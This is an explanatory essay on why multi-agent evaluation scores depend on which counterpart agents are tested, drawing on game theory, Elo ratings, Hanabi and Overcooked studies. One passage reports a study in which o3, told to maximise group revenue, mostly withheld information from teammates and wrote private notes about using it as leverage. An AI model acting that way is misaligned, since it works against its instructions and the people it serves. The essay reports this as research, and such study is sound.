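# Why multi-agent evaluation scores depend on the population of counterpart agents

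## What a multi-agent evaluation measures

A multi-agent evaluation puts an AI agent among other agents, lets them all act, and scores what happens. The others may be copies of the tested agent, competing products, short scripts, or people. Researchers use these tests to study how agents negotiate, share a resource, work in a team, or compete, and they usually publish one number per agent. That number may be points won, tasks completed, or a cooperation rate, which is the share of an agent's moves that the test counts as cooperative.

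The focal agent is the one whose score the evaluator reports. Any other agent it meets, partner or rival, is a counterpart. The evaluation tests the focal agent's policy. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy as a probability for each action the agent could take next, given everything it has observed and done so far. This definition covers both a script of a few lines and a language model with its instructions and tools. A policy can be reactive, so an agent that haggles with one seller and pays another at once may be following the same policy with both.

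In a single-agent test, the agent faces fixed tasks. A mathematics problem stays the same whoever attempts it and whatever steps they take. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) call this agent-versus-task evaluation and distinguish it from agent-versus-agent evaluation, as in Go or StarCraft, where the task is another agent. In agent-versus-agent evaluation, the result depends partly on the counterpart's policy. Leibo and colleagues point out that a policy that works well against one fixed set of co-players can become useless when the co-players change.

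### Three kinds of game

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's result depends on the choices of all the players. How the counterparts affect a score, and how much, depends on how far the players' interests align.

In a common-interest game, all players want the same outcome and win or lose together, like two people carrying a sofa down a staircase. Players can still fail, because these games often have several good solutions that are incompatible with each other. Driving on the left or on the right is safe, for example, provided that everyone does the same. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment on this problem. One copy of GPT-3.5, by now an old model, was trained on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and a second copy on the Indian convention of pulling over to the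 left. Although both models had the same aim and each followed a workable convention, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs when paired in simulated traffic, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Two-player zero-sum games have an equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing alone. A player who keeps to an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed at least a certain average payoff whatever the opponent does, which is convenient for evaluators. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone who picks each move at random with equal chances breaks even on average against anybody. To win more than the guaranteed amount, a player has to predict the opponent, and how much the player can win depends on how predictable the opponent is.

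Most dealings between people or firms are mixed-motive games, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two flatmates both want a clean kitchen, but each would rather the other cleaned it. In these games, playing an equilibrium strategy does not guarantee the equilibrium payoff, and a player may get much less if the counterpart plays something else. Most questions about cooperation and conflict concern games of this kind.

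### The prisoner's dilemma and the score table

The standard example of a mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950. Two players choose, each without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. The usual payoffs are these:

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| Focal agent cooperates | 3 each | 0 for the focal agent, 5 for the counterpart |
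| Focal agent defects | 5 for the focal agent, 0 for the counterpart | 1 each |

A player scores more by defecting, whether the counterpart cooperates (5 points instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). But if both players defect for this reason, they get 1 point each, when they would have gotten 3 each by cooperating.

In the repeated form the same two players meet for many rounds and can react to what happened before. If both know which round is the last, game theory still predicts defection throughout, since nobody can answer a defection in the final round, and the same reasoning then applies to the round before it, and so on back to the first. That prediction is for two players who both reason this way and expect each other to. Against a particular counterpart it can be poor advice, as three very simple strategies are enough to show. "Always cooperate" and "always defect" do what their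 names indicate. "Tit for tat" cooperates in the first round and afterwards repeats whatever the counterpart did in the previous one. Over ten rounds, they obtain the following totals:

| Focal agent | with always cooperate | with always defect | with tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

Tit for tat scores 9 against always defect because it earns nothing in the first round and 1 point in each of the other nine. Against tit for tat, always cooperate scores 30 and always defect scores 14, so following the advice to defect throughout lowers the score by 16 points.

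This grid is a score table. Call it M, and write M(i,j) for what agent i obtains with counterpart j. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) has the same layout: agents form the rows, and the columns hold tasks in one kind of evaluation and other agents in the other. To get from a row of the table to one reported number, the evaluator needs a population, meaning the set of counterparts together with how often the focal agent meets each of them. Write q(j) for the share of meetings that are with counterpart j. The reported score is then

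S(i;q) = Σⱼ q(j) · M(i,j),

that is, the entries in agent i's row, each multiplied by how often the agent meets that counterpart, and added up.

Suppose the three strategies are equally common. Tit for tat then scores (30 + 9 + 30) / 3 = 23. Now suppose that nine counterparts in ten always defect, and that the remaining tenth divides equally between the other two strategies. The score of tit for tat drops to 0.9 × 9 + 0.05 × 30 + 0.05 × 30 = 11.1. The formula works just as well with cooperation rates in the table. Tit for tat cooperates in every round with two of the counterparts and in one round out of ten with always defect, so its cooperation rate is 70% in the even population and 19% in the hostile one. The policy is identical in both cases. (Some changes of q go further and reverse the order of two agents.)

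A score is independent of q only when all the entries in the agent's row are equal. For example, Always cooperate has a cooperation rate of 100% with every counterpart, so q does not affect that rate. But q does affect its points, which range from 0 to 30 depending on the counterpart.

When a game has more than two seats, each column of the table represents a full line-up of counterparts. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (2014), an early formal treatment, defines an agent's social intelligence as such an average, with explicit weights for the line-ups, the environments and the agent's seat.

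### The weights in a published average

Every published average depends on a distribution q over counterpart agents, though few publications state it. If an evaluator lists twelve opponents and reports the mean result, q gives each a weight of one twelfth. If a website lets agents play whoever is online, q is the mix of agents that happened to be online.

Rating systems also weight opponents. Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn wins and losses into one number per player. Balduzzi and colleagues show that this number is essentially a uniform average, over the pool of players, of the logarithm of the player's odds of winning. Somebody can therefore raise an agent's rating, without improving its play against anyone, by entering many copies of an opponent that it beats.

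Averages over fixed tasks also depend on how the tasks are weighted. Even Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as performance over all computable tasks needs a weighting, and Balduzzi and colleagues note that the one it uses may favor the simplest tasks too heavily. In multi-agent tests, the counterparts also react to the focal agent, and releasing the agent changes the population it will meet. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. It cannot know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and competitors' vehicles or will soon make up most of the traffic, and the proportion may change from one day to the next if a competitor recalls its product.

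Some papers state openly that scores depend on the counterpart agents. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a "population return", which is an agent's result against a named collection of bots. The bots' own population returns range from about −648 to 288. The paper also reports how much the most successful exploiter among the bots can win from the agent. By that measure, RandBot, the random player, is almost impossible to exploit, losing 1.2, while several other bots lose 1,000, the maximum. Both measures would change with a different collection of bots.

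The common forms of multi-agent test differ in which entries of the table they fill:

- Self-play puts copies of the same agent in every seat, so that the score is M(i,i) and q gives all its weight to the agent itself.
- Cross-play pairs agents that came out of separate training runs or from separate developers.
- Ad hoc teamwork asks an agent to work with teammates whom it has not met before and with whom it has agreed nothing in advance.
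- A background population is a set of counterparts that the evaluator supplies and does not score.

One study can use several counterpart populations. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), for instance, language models played with copies of themselves, with partners that contributed fixed amounts, and in mixed groups.

### Capability, propensity and outcome

Even when q is stated, a reader may take the same score as a measure of capability, propensity or outcome. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes capability as what a subject can do and propensity as what it tends to do. Multi-agent tests also involve an outcome, which is what results for the group, such as total output or a collision avoided.

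*Capability Is Not Propensity* (Shah, Kartik and Karkar, 2026) applies the distinction to cooperative behaviour. It defines capability as what a model does when asked directly under benign conditions, and propensity as what it tends to do when the user applies pressure. Across ten scenarios from local politics, GPT-5.4 scored 5.0 out of 5 for preserving the other side's concerns when the user asked for honest advocacy, but 3.2 when the user asked for the sharpest framing and brief caveats. Claude Haiku refused or redirected every request to fake a consensus, so it looked safe on that test, but its score dropped by even more than GPT-5.4's under the milder request for sharp framing. This was a pilot with invented scenarios and a Claude model as the main judge, so the effect sizes are rough.

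A propensity also differs from a capability in that more of it is not always better. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore models success as most likely when a propensity lies within an "ideal band", neither too weak nor too strong. The strategy that always cooperates is an extreme case, because it earns nothing against one that always defects. Across six families of language models, capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone, which is a practical reason to measure them separately.

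*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a case in which all three differ. Ten copies of the same language model played a game of twenty rounds. Each agent had tasks that required four pieces of information, mostly held by other agents. Agents could request and send information without penalty, and senders kept their own copies, so an agent neither gained nor lost by sending. Every agent had instructions to maximise the revenue of the whole group. A simple program that asks for everything it needs and sends whatever others request completed about 204 tasks, which served as the ceiling.

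The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. With a system that truthfully answered every request, only an agent's skill at asking and submitting could hold it back. With a system that issued all the requests, the result depended on whether the agents sent what they had. In percent of the ceiling:

| Model | Answers automated (capability) | Requests automated (propensity) | Nothing automated (outcome) |
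|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94.9 | 15.2 | 16.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.3 | 18.6 | 38.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 25.6 | 86.4 | 30.5 |
| o3-mini | 92.1 | 17.2 | 50.4 |

GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash look similar in the last column, but GPT-5-mini knew how to play and mostly did not share, while Gemini-2.5-Flash shared readily and played badly. A second experiment supports the reading for o3, since a small bonus for each piece sent nearly tripled its output but raised that of Gemini-2.5-Flash by about 10%. 39% of o3's private notes also contained language about withholding information or using it as leverage, although Yadav and colleagues concede that such notes may be rationalisations of a choice rather than its cause.

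The separation is less clean than the column labels suggest. In ordinary play, o3-mini answered about 95% of the requests it received, though that count includes information nobody had asked for. When the system issued the requests, its group's score fell from 50% of the ceiling to 17%. If willingness to share were fixed, better requests should not have lowered the score. The number of automated requests may have changed how the model responded, but the published figures are not enough to tell. The capability scores also depend on a particular population, counterparts that always answer and never lie. Every seat held the same model, so the outcome column describes groups of ten identical agents and does not show what one o3 would do among nine agents that share freely.

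A developer or regulator sets a pre-release threshold in advance, and a test result that crosses it triggers safeguards or blocks release. That result is S(i;q) for the evaluator's choice of population q, but the released agent will meet a population that the evaluator did not choose and may not be able to describe.

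## How a change of counterparts reverses a score

The argument that a multi-agent score describes more than the focal agent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A reported score is an average over a population of counterparts.
2. The entries in that average differ between counterparts, either because the focal agent reacts to whom it meets or because the same behaviour brings different results.
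3. Nothing in the test itself makes one population the correct one.
4. The score is therefore not a property of the focal agent alone.

Testing an agent with a single counterpart is equivalent to averaging its scores with all the weight on that counterpart's column of the score table. Some evaluators instead report the agent's worst result with any counterpart, or take the weights from a game-theoretic equilibrium, but both methods still require someone to choose the list of counterparts first.

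Whether the entries differ depends on the agent and on what the evaluator measures. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, for instance, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what four of the five language models contributed. The prisoner's dilemma shows how much such differences can matter, even when every agent follows a one-line rule.

### Reversing a ranking and a pass mark

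Over ten rounds, always defect earns 50 points against a cooperator, 14 against tit for tat and 10 against another defector. Tit for tat earns 30 against either a cooperator or another tit for tat player, and 9 against a defector.

Suppose 80% of the counterparts always cooperate and 20% play tit for tat. Always defect then scores 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 14 = 42.8, and tit for tat scores 30. If instead half the counterparts play tit for tat and half always defect, tit for tat scores 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 9 = 19.5, and always defect scores 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12.

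| Population | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% always cooperate, 20% tit for tat | 30 | 42.8 | 30 |
| One third of each strategy | 20 | 24.7 | 23 |
| 50% tit for tat, 50% always defect | 15 | 12 | 19.5 |

The always-defect strategy drops from first place to last. Running more matches would not show which ranking is right, because the game involves no luck and every entry is exact.

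If c, t and d are the shares of counterparts that always cooperate, play tit for tat and always defect, then tit for tat leads always defect by 16t − 20c − d, and the order changes where this lead is zero. In a population without defectors, tit for tat leads once it makes up more than five ninths of the counterparts. In a population without unconditional cooperators, it needs to make up only more than one seventeenth, about 6%. An evaluator who leaves out unconditional cooperators, the easiest counterparts to exploit, therefore nearly ensures that tit for tat scores higher.

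A pass or fail result based on behaviour can also reverse. Tit for tat stops cooperating after the first round only with defectors, so its cooperation rate is 1 − 0.9d. If an agent must cooperate in at least 60% of rounds to pass, tit for tat passes only while d is at most 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. Although it never defects first, it passes with 40% defectors, when its rate is 64%, but fails with 50%, when its rate is 55%.

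If an agent cooperates at rate h with friendly counterparts and at a lower rate l with hostile ones, its average cooperation rate falls below a pass mark m once the hostile share exceeds (h − m)/(h − l). An agent with rates of 95% and 40% would meet a 60% pass mark until about 64% of its counterparts were hostile.

For an agent that ignores its counterparts, h equals l and only the points change. In the table above, for example, the points for always defect rise from 12 to 42.8.

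### Whether one population is the correct one

Even with equal weights, an agent's score depends on which counterparts the evaluator chose to list. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three agents in which A nearly always beats B, B nearly always beats C, and C nearly always beats A. On a uniform average of log odds (the logarithm of the odds of winning), all three tie at zero. If the evaluator adds a second copy of C to the list, B rises to 1.15 and A falls to −1.15, which ranks B first and A last even though no agent plays differently.

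*Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* points out that testing agents against socially intelligent counterparts is circular, since choosing those counterparts requires a measure of their social intelligence. One earlier proposal avoids this circularity by starting with some distribution of agents, raising the weight of those that perform best, and repeating the process. The evaluator still has to pick the starting distribution.

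A better choice is the population that the agent will meet in use. A firm that wants to know how its purchasing agent will deal with its ten regular suppliers can test it against those suppliers' agents. But the weights then depend on the firm's purpose, so another firm would need different weights for the same agent. The population may also change after release.

The conclusion therefore holds for any agent whose row in the table has unequal entries. Anyone who repeats the test with the same counterparts in the same proportions should still get the same score, apart from sampling error, so the score is not arbitrary. Within a given game, the agent's row of entries stays the same when the population changes, but an average discards most of the information in that row.

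### When a ranking survives

One agent scores at least as high as another under every weighting of the population if and only if its entry is at least as high in every column. Tit for tat meets this condition relative to always cooperate in the three-strategy table. Both earn 30 points in each of two columns, but in the column for always defect, tit for tat earns 9 and always cooperate earns 0.

However, the guarantee covers only the columns in the table. It can fail if the population includes a counterpart that defects in the first round and then copies the focal agent's previous move. Against this counterpart, always cooperate earns nothing in the first round and 3 points in each of the other nine, for a total of 27. Tit for tat and the counterpart take turns defecting against each other, so tit for tat earns 5 points in every other round, for a total of 25. Always cooperate therefore scores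 higher than tit for tat in a population made up mostly of this counterpart.

A stronger condition also keeps the size of the lead fixed. Suppose that every entry is the sum of something about the focal agent and something about the counterpart:

M(i,j) = a(i) + b(j).

Balduzzi and colleagues write the same condition for tests on fixed tasks as the agent's skill minus the task's difficulty. The score of agent i is then a(i) plus the population's average of b(j). That average is the same for every focal agent, so the difference between agents i and k is always a(i) − a(k).

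When scores are additive, changing the counterparts preserves the agents' ranking but can change their scores. Suppose that one agent has a = 12 and another has a = 9, and that easy counterparts add 10 points while hard ones subtract 4. The agents score 22 and 19 with easy counterparts, and 8 and 5 with hard ones. The first agent leads by 3 points both times, but if the pass mark is 15, both agents pass with easy counterparts and fail with hard ones.

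A fixed reference point can sometimes set the level of the scores. Elo predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 100 to every rating changes no prediction. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) sets the level by giving a rating of zero to MoHex, a program that plays the board game Hex perfectly on small boards. This works in a game with a known perfect player, but the repeated prisoner's dilemma has no such player because the best strategy depends on the counterpart.

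In most tables, adding the two parts does not reproduce every entry. The remainder is the interaction, which measures how much better or worse an agent does with a particular counterpart than its own average and the counterpart's average predict. The overall average of the three-strategy table is 22.6 points. Always defect averages 2.1 points above this, and focal agents average 2.1 points above it when they meet tit for tat. Adding these gives a prediction of 26.8 for always defect with tit for tat, but always defect earns 14.

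| Focal agent and counterpart | Additive prediction | Actual points | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect with always cooperate | 38.8 | 50 | +11.2 |
| Always defect with always defect | 8.4 | 10 | +1.6 |
| Always defect with tit for tat | 26.8 | 14 | −12.8 |
| Tit for tat with always cooperate | 37.1 | 30 | −7.1 |
| Tit for tat with always defect | 6.8 | 9 | +2.2 |
| Tit for tat with tit for tat | 25.1 | 30 | +4.9 |

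Across all nine entries, the counterpart accounts for about 74% of the variation, the interaction for 24% and the focal agent for 2%. These shares would differ for strategies other than the three hand-picked here, but they illustrate why rankings are fragile. Averaged equally over the three counterparts, always defect leads tit for tat by 1.7 points. When the counterpart is tit for tat, the interactions shift the comparison by 17.7 points in the other direction, which puts tit for tat 16 points ahead. A lead holds in every population only if it is at least as large as the largest such shift against it.

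### Transitive and cyclic parts

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) prove in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that every two-player zero-sum game with interchangeable seats is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, an agent's result against a counterpart is the agent's rating minus the counterpart's. In the cyclic part, every agent's results average zero, so wins against some agents balance losses against others.

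In a purely transitive game, the same agent comes out best whichever opponents are chosen. Rock-paper-scissors is purely cyclic, and all three moves get the same Elo rating. Elo therefore predicts that paper will beat rock half the time, although paper always beats rock.

Strong programs can form cycles too. In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues examined results between Zen, a Go program, and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one with a value network (which estimates who is winning) and one with a policy network (which proposes moves). The value version beat the policy version in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen practically every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60%. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. An evaluator could put any of the three programs first by choosing the program it beats as the opponent. Across eight Go programs, including these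 three, adding a simple cyclic term to the ratings cut a measure of total prediction error from 0.85 to 0.35.

The ratings this split produces still depend on the population. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to language model alignment, defines an agent's transitive rating as its expected payoff against a uniform population and the cyclic part as whatever is left. The split is unique only once the set of agents is fixed. In the example above, the game is entirely cyclic with one copy of C, but adding a second copy makes part of the cycle appear as a difference in rating between A and B.

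A game without cycles can still produce reversals. In *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) call a game transitive if, whenever one player usually beats a second and the second usually beats a third, the first usually beats the third. This is a weaker condition than the one Balduzzi and colleagues use. The paper describes a family of three-player games that meet it and in which Elo can still rank the wrong player first. For example, suppose Ann beats both Ben and Cleo in 55% of games, while Ben beats Cleo in 95%. If each player meets all three equally often, including a copy of themselves that they beat half the time, Ann wins only 53% of her games and Ben wins 63%, even though Ann usually beats both of the others. Ben's average overtakes Ann's once Cleo makes up more than one ninth of the opponents, because he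 beats Cleo much more often than Ann does.

How often this matters depends on the game. Bertrand and colleagues fitted ratings to 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and 1.7 million games of StarCraft II, a strategy game. For pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, they recovered an order without cycles. StarCraft II looked less orderly than chess, even for pairs with more than 200 games.

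### Whether real agents are nearly additive

A defender of single scores could accept all of this and reply that real agents' scores are nearly additive. Good players tend to be good against everybody, and the interactions may be too small to matter in practice.

The best evidence for this view comes from Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*. They generated fifty two-player card games with betting and had twelve language models play more than 40,000 matches. They then fitted a purely additive model, in which the margin between two language models is the difference between their strengths. The fitted strengths ranged from +0.72 chips per game for GPT-6 Astra to −2.56 for Llama 3.3 70B. In 41 of the 47 pairs that met, the language model with the higher fitted strength came out ahead, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant.

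The strengths also carried over when some of the models played against fixed programs written by language models. Each extra chip of strength corresponded to roughly one extra chip of margin. When the researchers had simple random strategies play each other, the interaction between the two players' strategies accounted for a median of only 0.06% of the variation in outcomes.

This is good evidence that, in these games, a strong model stays ahead of a much weaker one whoever the opponent is. It is weaker evidence about close comparisons. The four strongest models are within 0.1 chips of one another, so a very small interaction could reorder them. Llama is about two chips behind the next weakest model, so its pairings would agree with the ranking even if the interactions were considerable. The three newest models met only three to five opponents each. The ranking also changed somewhat when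 the researchers fitted it to wins instead of chips, and the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.77. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) notes that one agent's advantage over another may be measured as expected winnings, a win rate or log odds, and a table that is additive in one of these units need not be additive in another.

The games also leave little room for interaction. Each match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier deals and no information about who the opponent was. In the researchers' simulations, choosing the best action against a specific opponent instead of against the whole population changed the result by at most 0.05 standard deviations in any of the fifty games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, tit for tat differs from always cooperate only after the first round, in how it responds to the counterpart. Near-additivity is most in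 doubt in cooperative games, games with more players and play over several deals, all of which Shadarevian and colleagues leave to future work.

Settling the matter there would take a complete table, with every focal agent playing every counterpart several times. *MedicalHarness* (2026) uses this layout to study how much a medical benchmark score depends on the harness, the software that connects a language model to its tools. It runs every model with every harness repeatedly and splits the variation in scores into shares for the model, the harness, their interaction and differences between runs. The same calculation, with counterparts in place of harnesses, would test additivity. The repeated runs are necessary because one run per pair is not enough to distinguish an interaction from chance.

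Social psychologists use a similar tool for people, the Social Relations Model, which divides behaviour between two individuals into what is typical of the actor, what the partner tends to draw out of everyone, and what is specific to their relationship. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) cites this model as a reason to study a language model's messages in relation to a particular partner.

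A test of additivity for agents has to check each pair of agents for reversals and each agent for changes between pass and fail, because a small interaction share is not enough by itself. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a study of AI judges that borrows methods from wargaming, compared ways of adjudicating submissions under different harnesses. Individual submissions clearly flipped from one verdict to another, but the flips cancelled out in the averages, so the interaction between method and harness accounted for 0.0% of the variation in average odds.

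The table must also include the relevant kinds of counterpart, because additivity among twelve agents is weak evidence about a thirteenth that plays differently. Balduzzi and colleagues observe in the 2019 paper that a seemingly inferior agent may belong to a cycle that the evaluator has only partly seen. For example, someone who had watched only rock and paper would conclude that rock is the weaker move, because they had not seen it beat scissors.

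## Self-play and cross-play

Suppose two developers each train a driving agent on simulated roads that have no rule about which side to use. One agent learns to keep left and the other learns to keep right. On a road full of its own copies, each agent passes all oncoming traffic safely and scores 100%. When the two agents meet each other, they crash. Neither agent is less cooperative than the other, since both developers rewarded only avoiding crashes and each agent follows a rule that works when everyone else follows it.

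Testing an agent with copies of itself cannot reveal this problem, because the crash occurs only when different agents are paired. The scores for those pairings are the off-diagonal entries of the score table, which only cross-play fills in.

### Four kinds of pairing

Self-play can mean a way of training or a test. In self-play training, one learning process controls every player and improves them all together. Researchers usually use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that bring more reward. They run the training several times with different random seeds (numbers that determine the chance events of a run), and each run produces a separate agent.

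Pairing agents from different runs of one method is the cheapest form of cross-play. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual formulas. For n runs,

average self-play = (1/n) · Σᵢ M(i,i)

average cross-play = 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ M(i,j).

The difference between the average self-play and cross-play scores measures how much the agents rely on a partner from their own training run. If five of ten driving agents keep left and five keep right, each gets safely past a copy of itself and four of the other nine agents, so average self-play is 100% and average cross-play is 44%.

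Evaluators can also pair agents that came from different methods, or let people take the other seats.

| Counterparts | What a high score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the agent | It can do the task with a partner that shares all its conventions | How it does with anyone else |
| Agents from other runs of the same method | The method leads to compatible conventions from run to run | Whether agents built in another way share those conventions |
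| Agents from other methods | It works with those particular agents | How it does with people and with agents not on the list |
| People | It works with people like the participants, who may have adapted to it | How it does with other people and with AI agents |

In mixed-motive games, a self-play score can also fail to show how an agent treats hostile counterparts. The strategies "always cooperate" and "tit for tat", for example, score the same when paired with a copy of themselves but respond differently to a defector. Many tests of language models also use self-play, including the information-sharing game of Yadav and colleagues.

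### How training with copies produces conventions

A driving agent trains with a copy of itself, and each chooses the left side with probability p. Going left is therefore safe with probability p, and going right with probability 1 − p. At the start p is 0.5, so both sides are equally good. A few chance events then push p to, say, 0.51. Left now earns slightly more reward than right, so training raises p, which makes left better still, until the agent always drives on the left. In another run, chance pushes p below 0.5, and the agent ends up always driving on the right. Each agent earns the full reward with its own copy, so further training does not lead the two agents to choose the same side.

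In a more complicated game, agents settle many choices like this at once, including what their signals mean. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) mentions agents for the card game Hanabi that had learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, a convention no person would guess.

Self-play training had produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, and Carroll and colleagues explain why this success may not carry over to teamwork. In a two-player zero-sum game, a counterpart who departs from best play can only help the agent. In their example, the agent plans for a payoff of 3 against a perfect opponent and gets 7 when the opponent errs. In the cooperative version, the agent aims for 8 but gets 1 when its partner does something unexpected.

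### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked from 1 to 5, and the team tries to build a stack in each colour in ascending order. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On a turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint by pointing out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand. The team starts with eight hint tokens, uses one for each hint, and regains one for each discard. It loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that does not fit. The team scores one point for each card on the stacks, up to a maximum of 25.

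Hanabi players have too few hints to describe every card, so strong teams give the hints extra meaning. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) reports that a scripted program called WTFWThat averages 24.89 points in five-player self-play. Each of its hints is a coded message that lets all the other players work out something about their own cards, but only if they know the code.

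Bard and colleagues then tested agents that had taught themselves the game. In two-player self-play, the best agent trained with a method called ACHA averaged 22.73 points, and the best trained with Rainbow, another method, averaged 20.64. The researchers took ten strong ACHA agents from separate runs, added the best Rainbow agent, and had every pair play 1,000 games. Each agent scored 20 or more when paired with a copy of itself. Scores dropped sharply when agents played with the others, and some agents scored essentially zero with every partner but themselves. One ACHA agent used colour hints to tell its partner that the fourth card could be discarded, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play.

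Part of this drop comes from the scoring rule, since a team that loses its third life gets zero however many cards it has played. But the agents did misunderstand each other. SmartBot, a scripted program, crashed when the researchers tried to add it, because ACHA agents made moves that its rules treated as impossible. Even after simple repairs, its pairings with ACHA agents scored zero.

The Rainbow agents learned nearly the same strategy in every run, so they would probably have done well in cross-play with each other. An evaluator who ran only that test would have missed their trouble with ACHA partners.

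### Other-Play

A year later, *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way of training agents for partners they have never met. In its introductory example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play training settles on one of the nine, so an agent scores 1 point when paired with a copy of itself. Two agents from separate runs match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, the only one they can both single out without communicating.

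Other-Play leads agents to that lever as follows:

1. The researchers list the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling it that leave the game itself unchanged. In the lever game these are all reshufflings of the nine equal levers. In Hanabi they are all ways of swapping the colours.
2. For every training game, each agent gets its own random relabelling, so a card that one agent sees as red may be blue to its partner.
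3. The agents learn from the shared score as usual.
4. A convention tied to a label now fails, because "lever 3" is a different lever for the partner. Strategies that do not depend on labels keep working, and training strengthens them.

Self-play training maximises J(π¹, π²), where J is the expected team score and π¹ and π² are the two players' policies. Other-Play maximises the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all relabellings φ. In the lever game, each of the nine levers averages 0.11 and the tenth averages 0.9, so an Other-Play agent chooses the tenth. It would score 0.9 in a self-play test, below a self-play agent's 1, but in cross-play between separate runs of the same method it would still score 0.9, while self-play agents would average 0.11.

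For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues started from SAD, the leading learning method at the time. They trained twelve agents for each variant, using four network designs with three seeds each. Some variants added a training task (AUX) in which the agent predicts whether a card is playable.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
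| SAD with AUX | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with AUX and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores all lie within 0.16 points of one another, while the cross-play scores range over almost 20. The cross-play averages also depend on which agents are in the group. Leaving out the worst of the twelve agents raises the average for SAD with Other-Play from 15.32 to 18.28. Other-Play removes only the conventions tied to particular colours. One agent still used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

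The researchers also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play bot and one with a leading self-play bot. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. The Other-Play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The self-play bot had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed, more than twice its average with people. Teams lost their last life in 45% of games with the Other-Play bot and 85% with the self-play bot but kept their points, so both averages would be lower under the rule that Bard and colleagues used.

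Wolski and colleagues recently asked whether cross-play between agents that differ only in their random seed is a fair substitute for cross-play between agents that different teams have programmed. They wrote 22 versions of Other-Play with different code-level details, trained eight agents with each, and kept the 11 versions whose agents did well enough in self-play. In Yokai, a newer cooperative benchmark, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. This supports using cross-play between seeds as a substitute, at least in one game and when all the agents use Other-Play, since the study did not pair agents trained with different methods.

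In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built stand-ins that imitate human Hanabi players, to test how well agents play with people. They host the stand-ins on a controlled system so that every developer can test with the same partners. According to *The Convention Gap* (2026), the stand-ins learned from games on hanab.live, a public website. A score with them therefore measures how well an agent plays with imitations of that site's players, who may not play like members of a board game club.

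### Overcooked with human partners

Carroll and colleagues tested self-play agents in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and make three-onion soups, earning 20 points for each one they serve. The researchers used five kitchen layouts. They trained one agent with copies of itself, another in a small group of learning agents, and a third with a model that imitated people. They had recorded about 16 games between humans per layout. They built the model from one part of these recordings and used the rest to build a separate simulated human for testing.

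They then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent that had trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than the other two. It was clearly ahead in three kitchens and about level with the best of the others in two. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot and waited for soup from it while their human partners filled the bottom one. In another, where the cooks move around a ring, the self-play agents acted as if traffic would go one way for each part of the job, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

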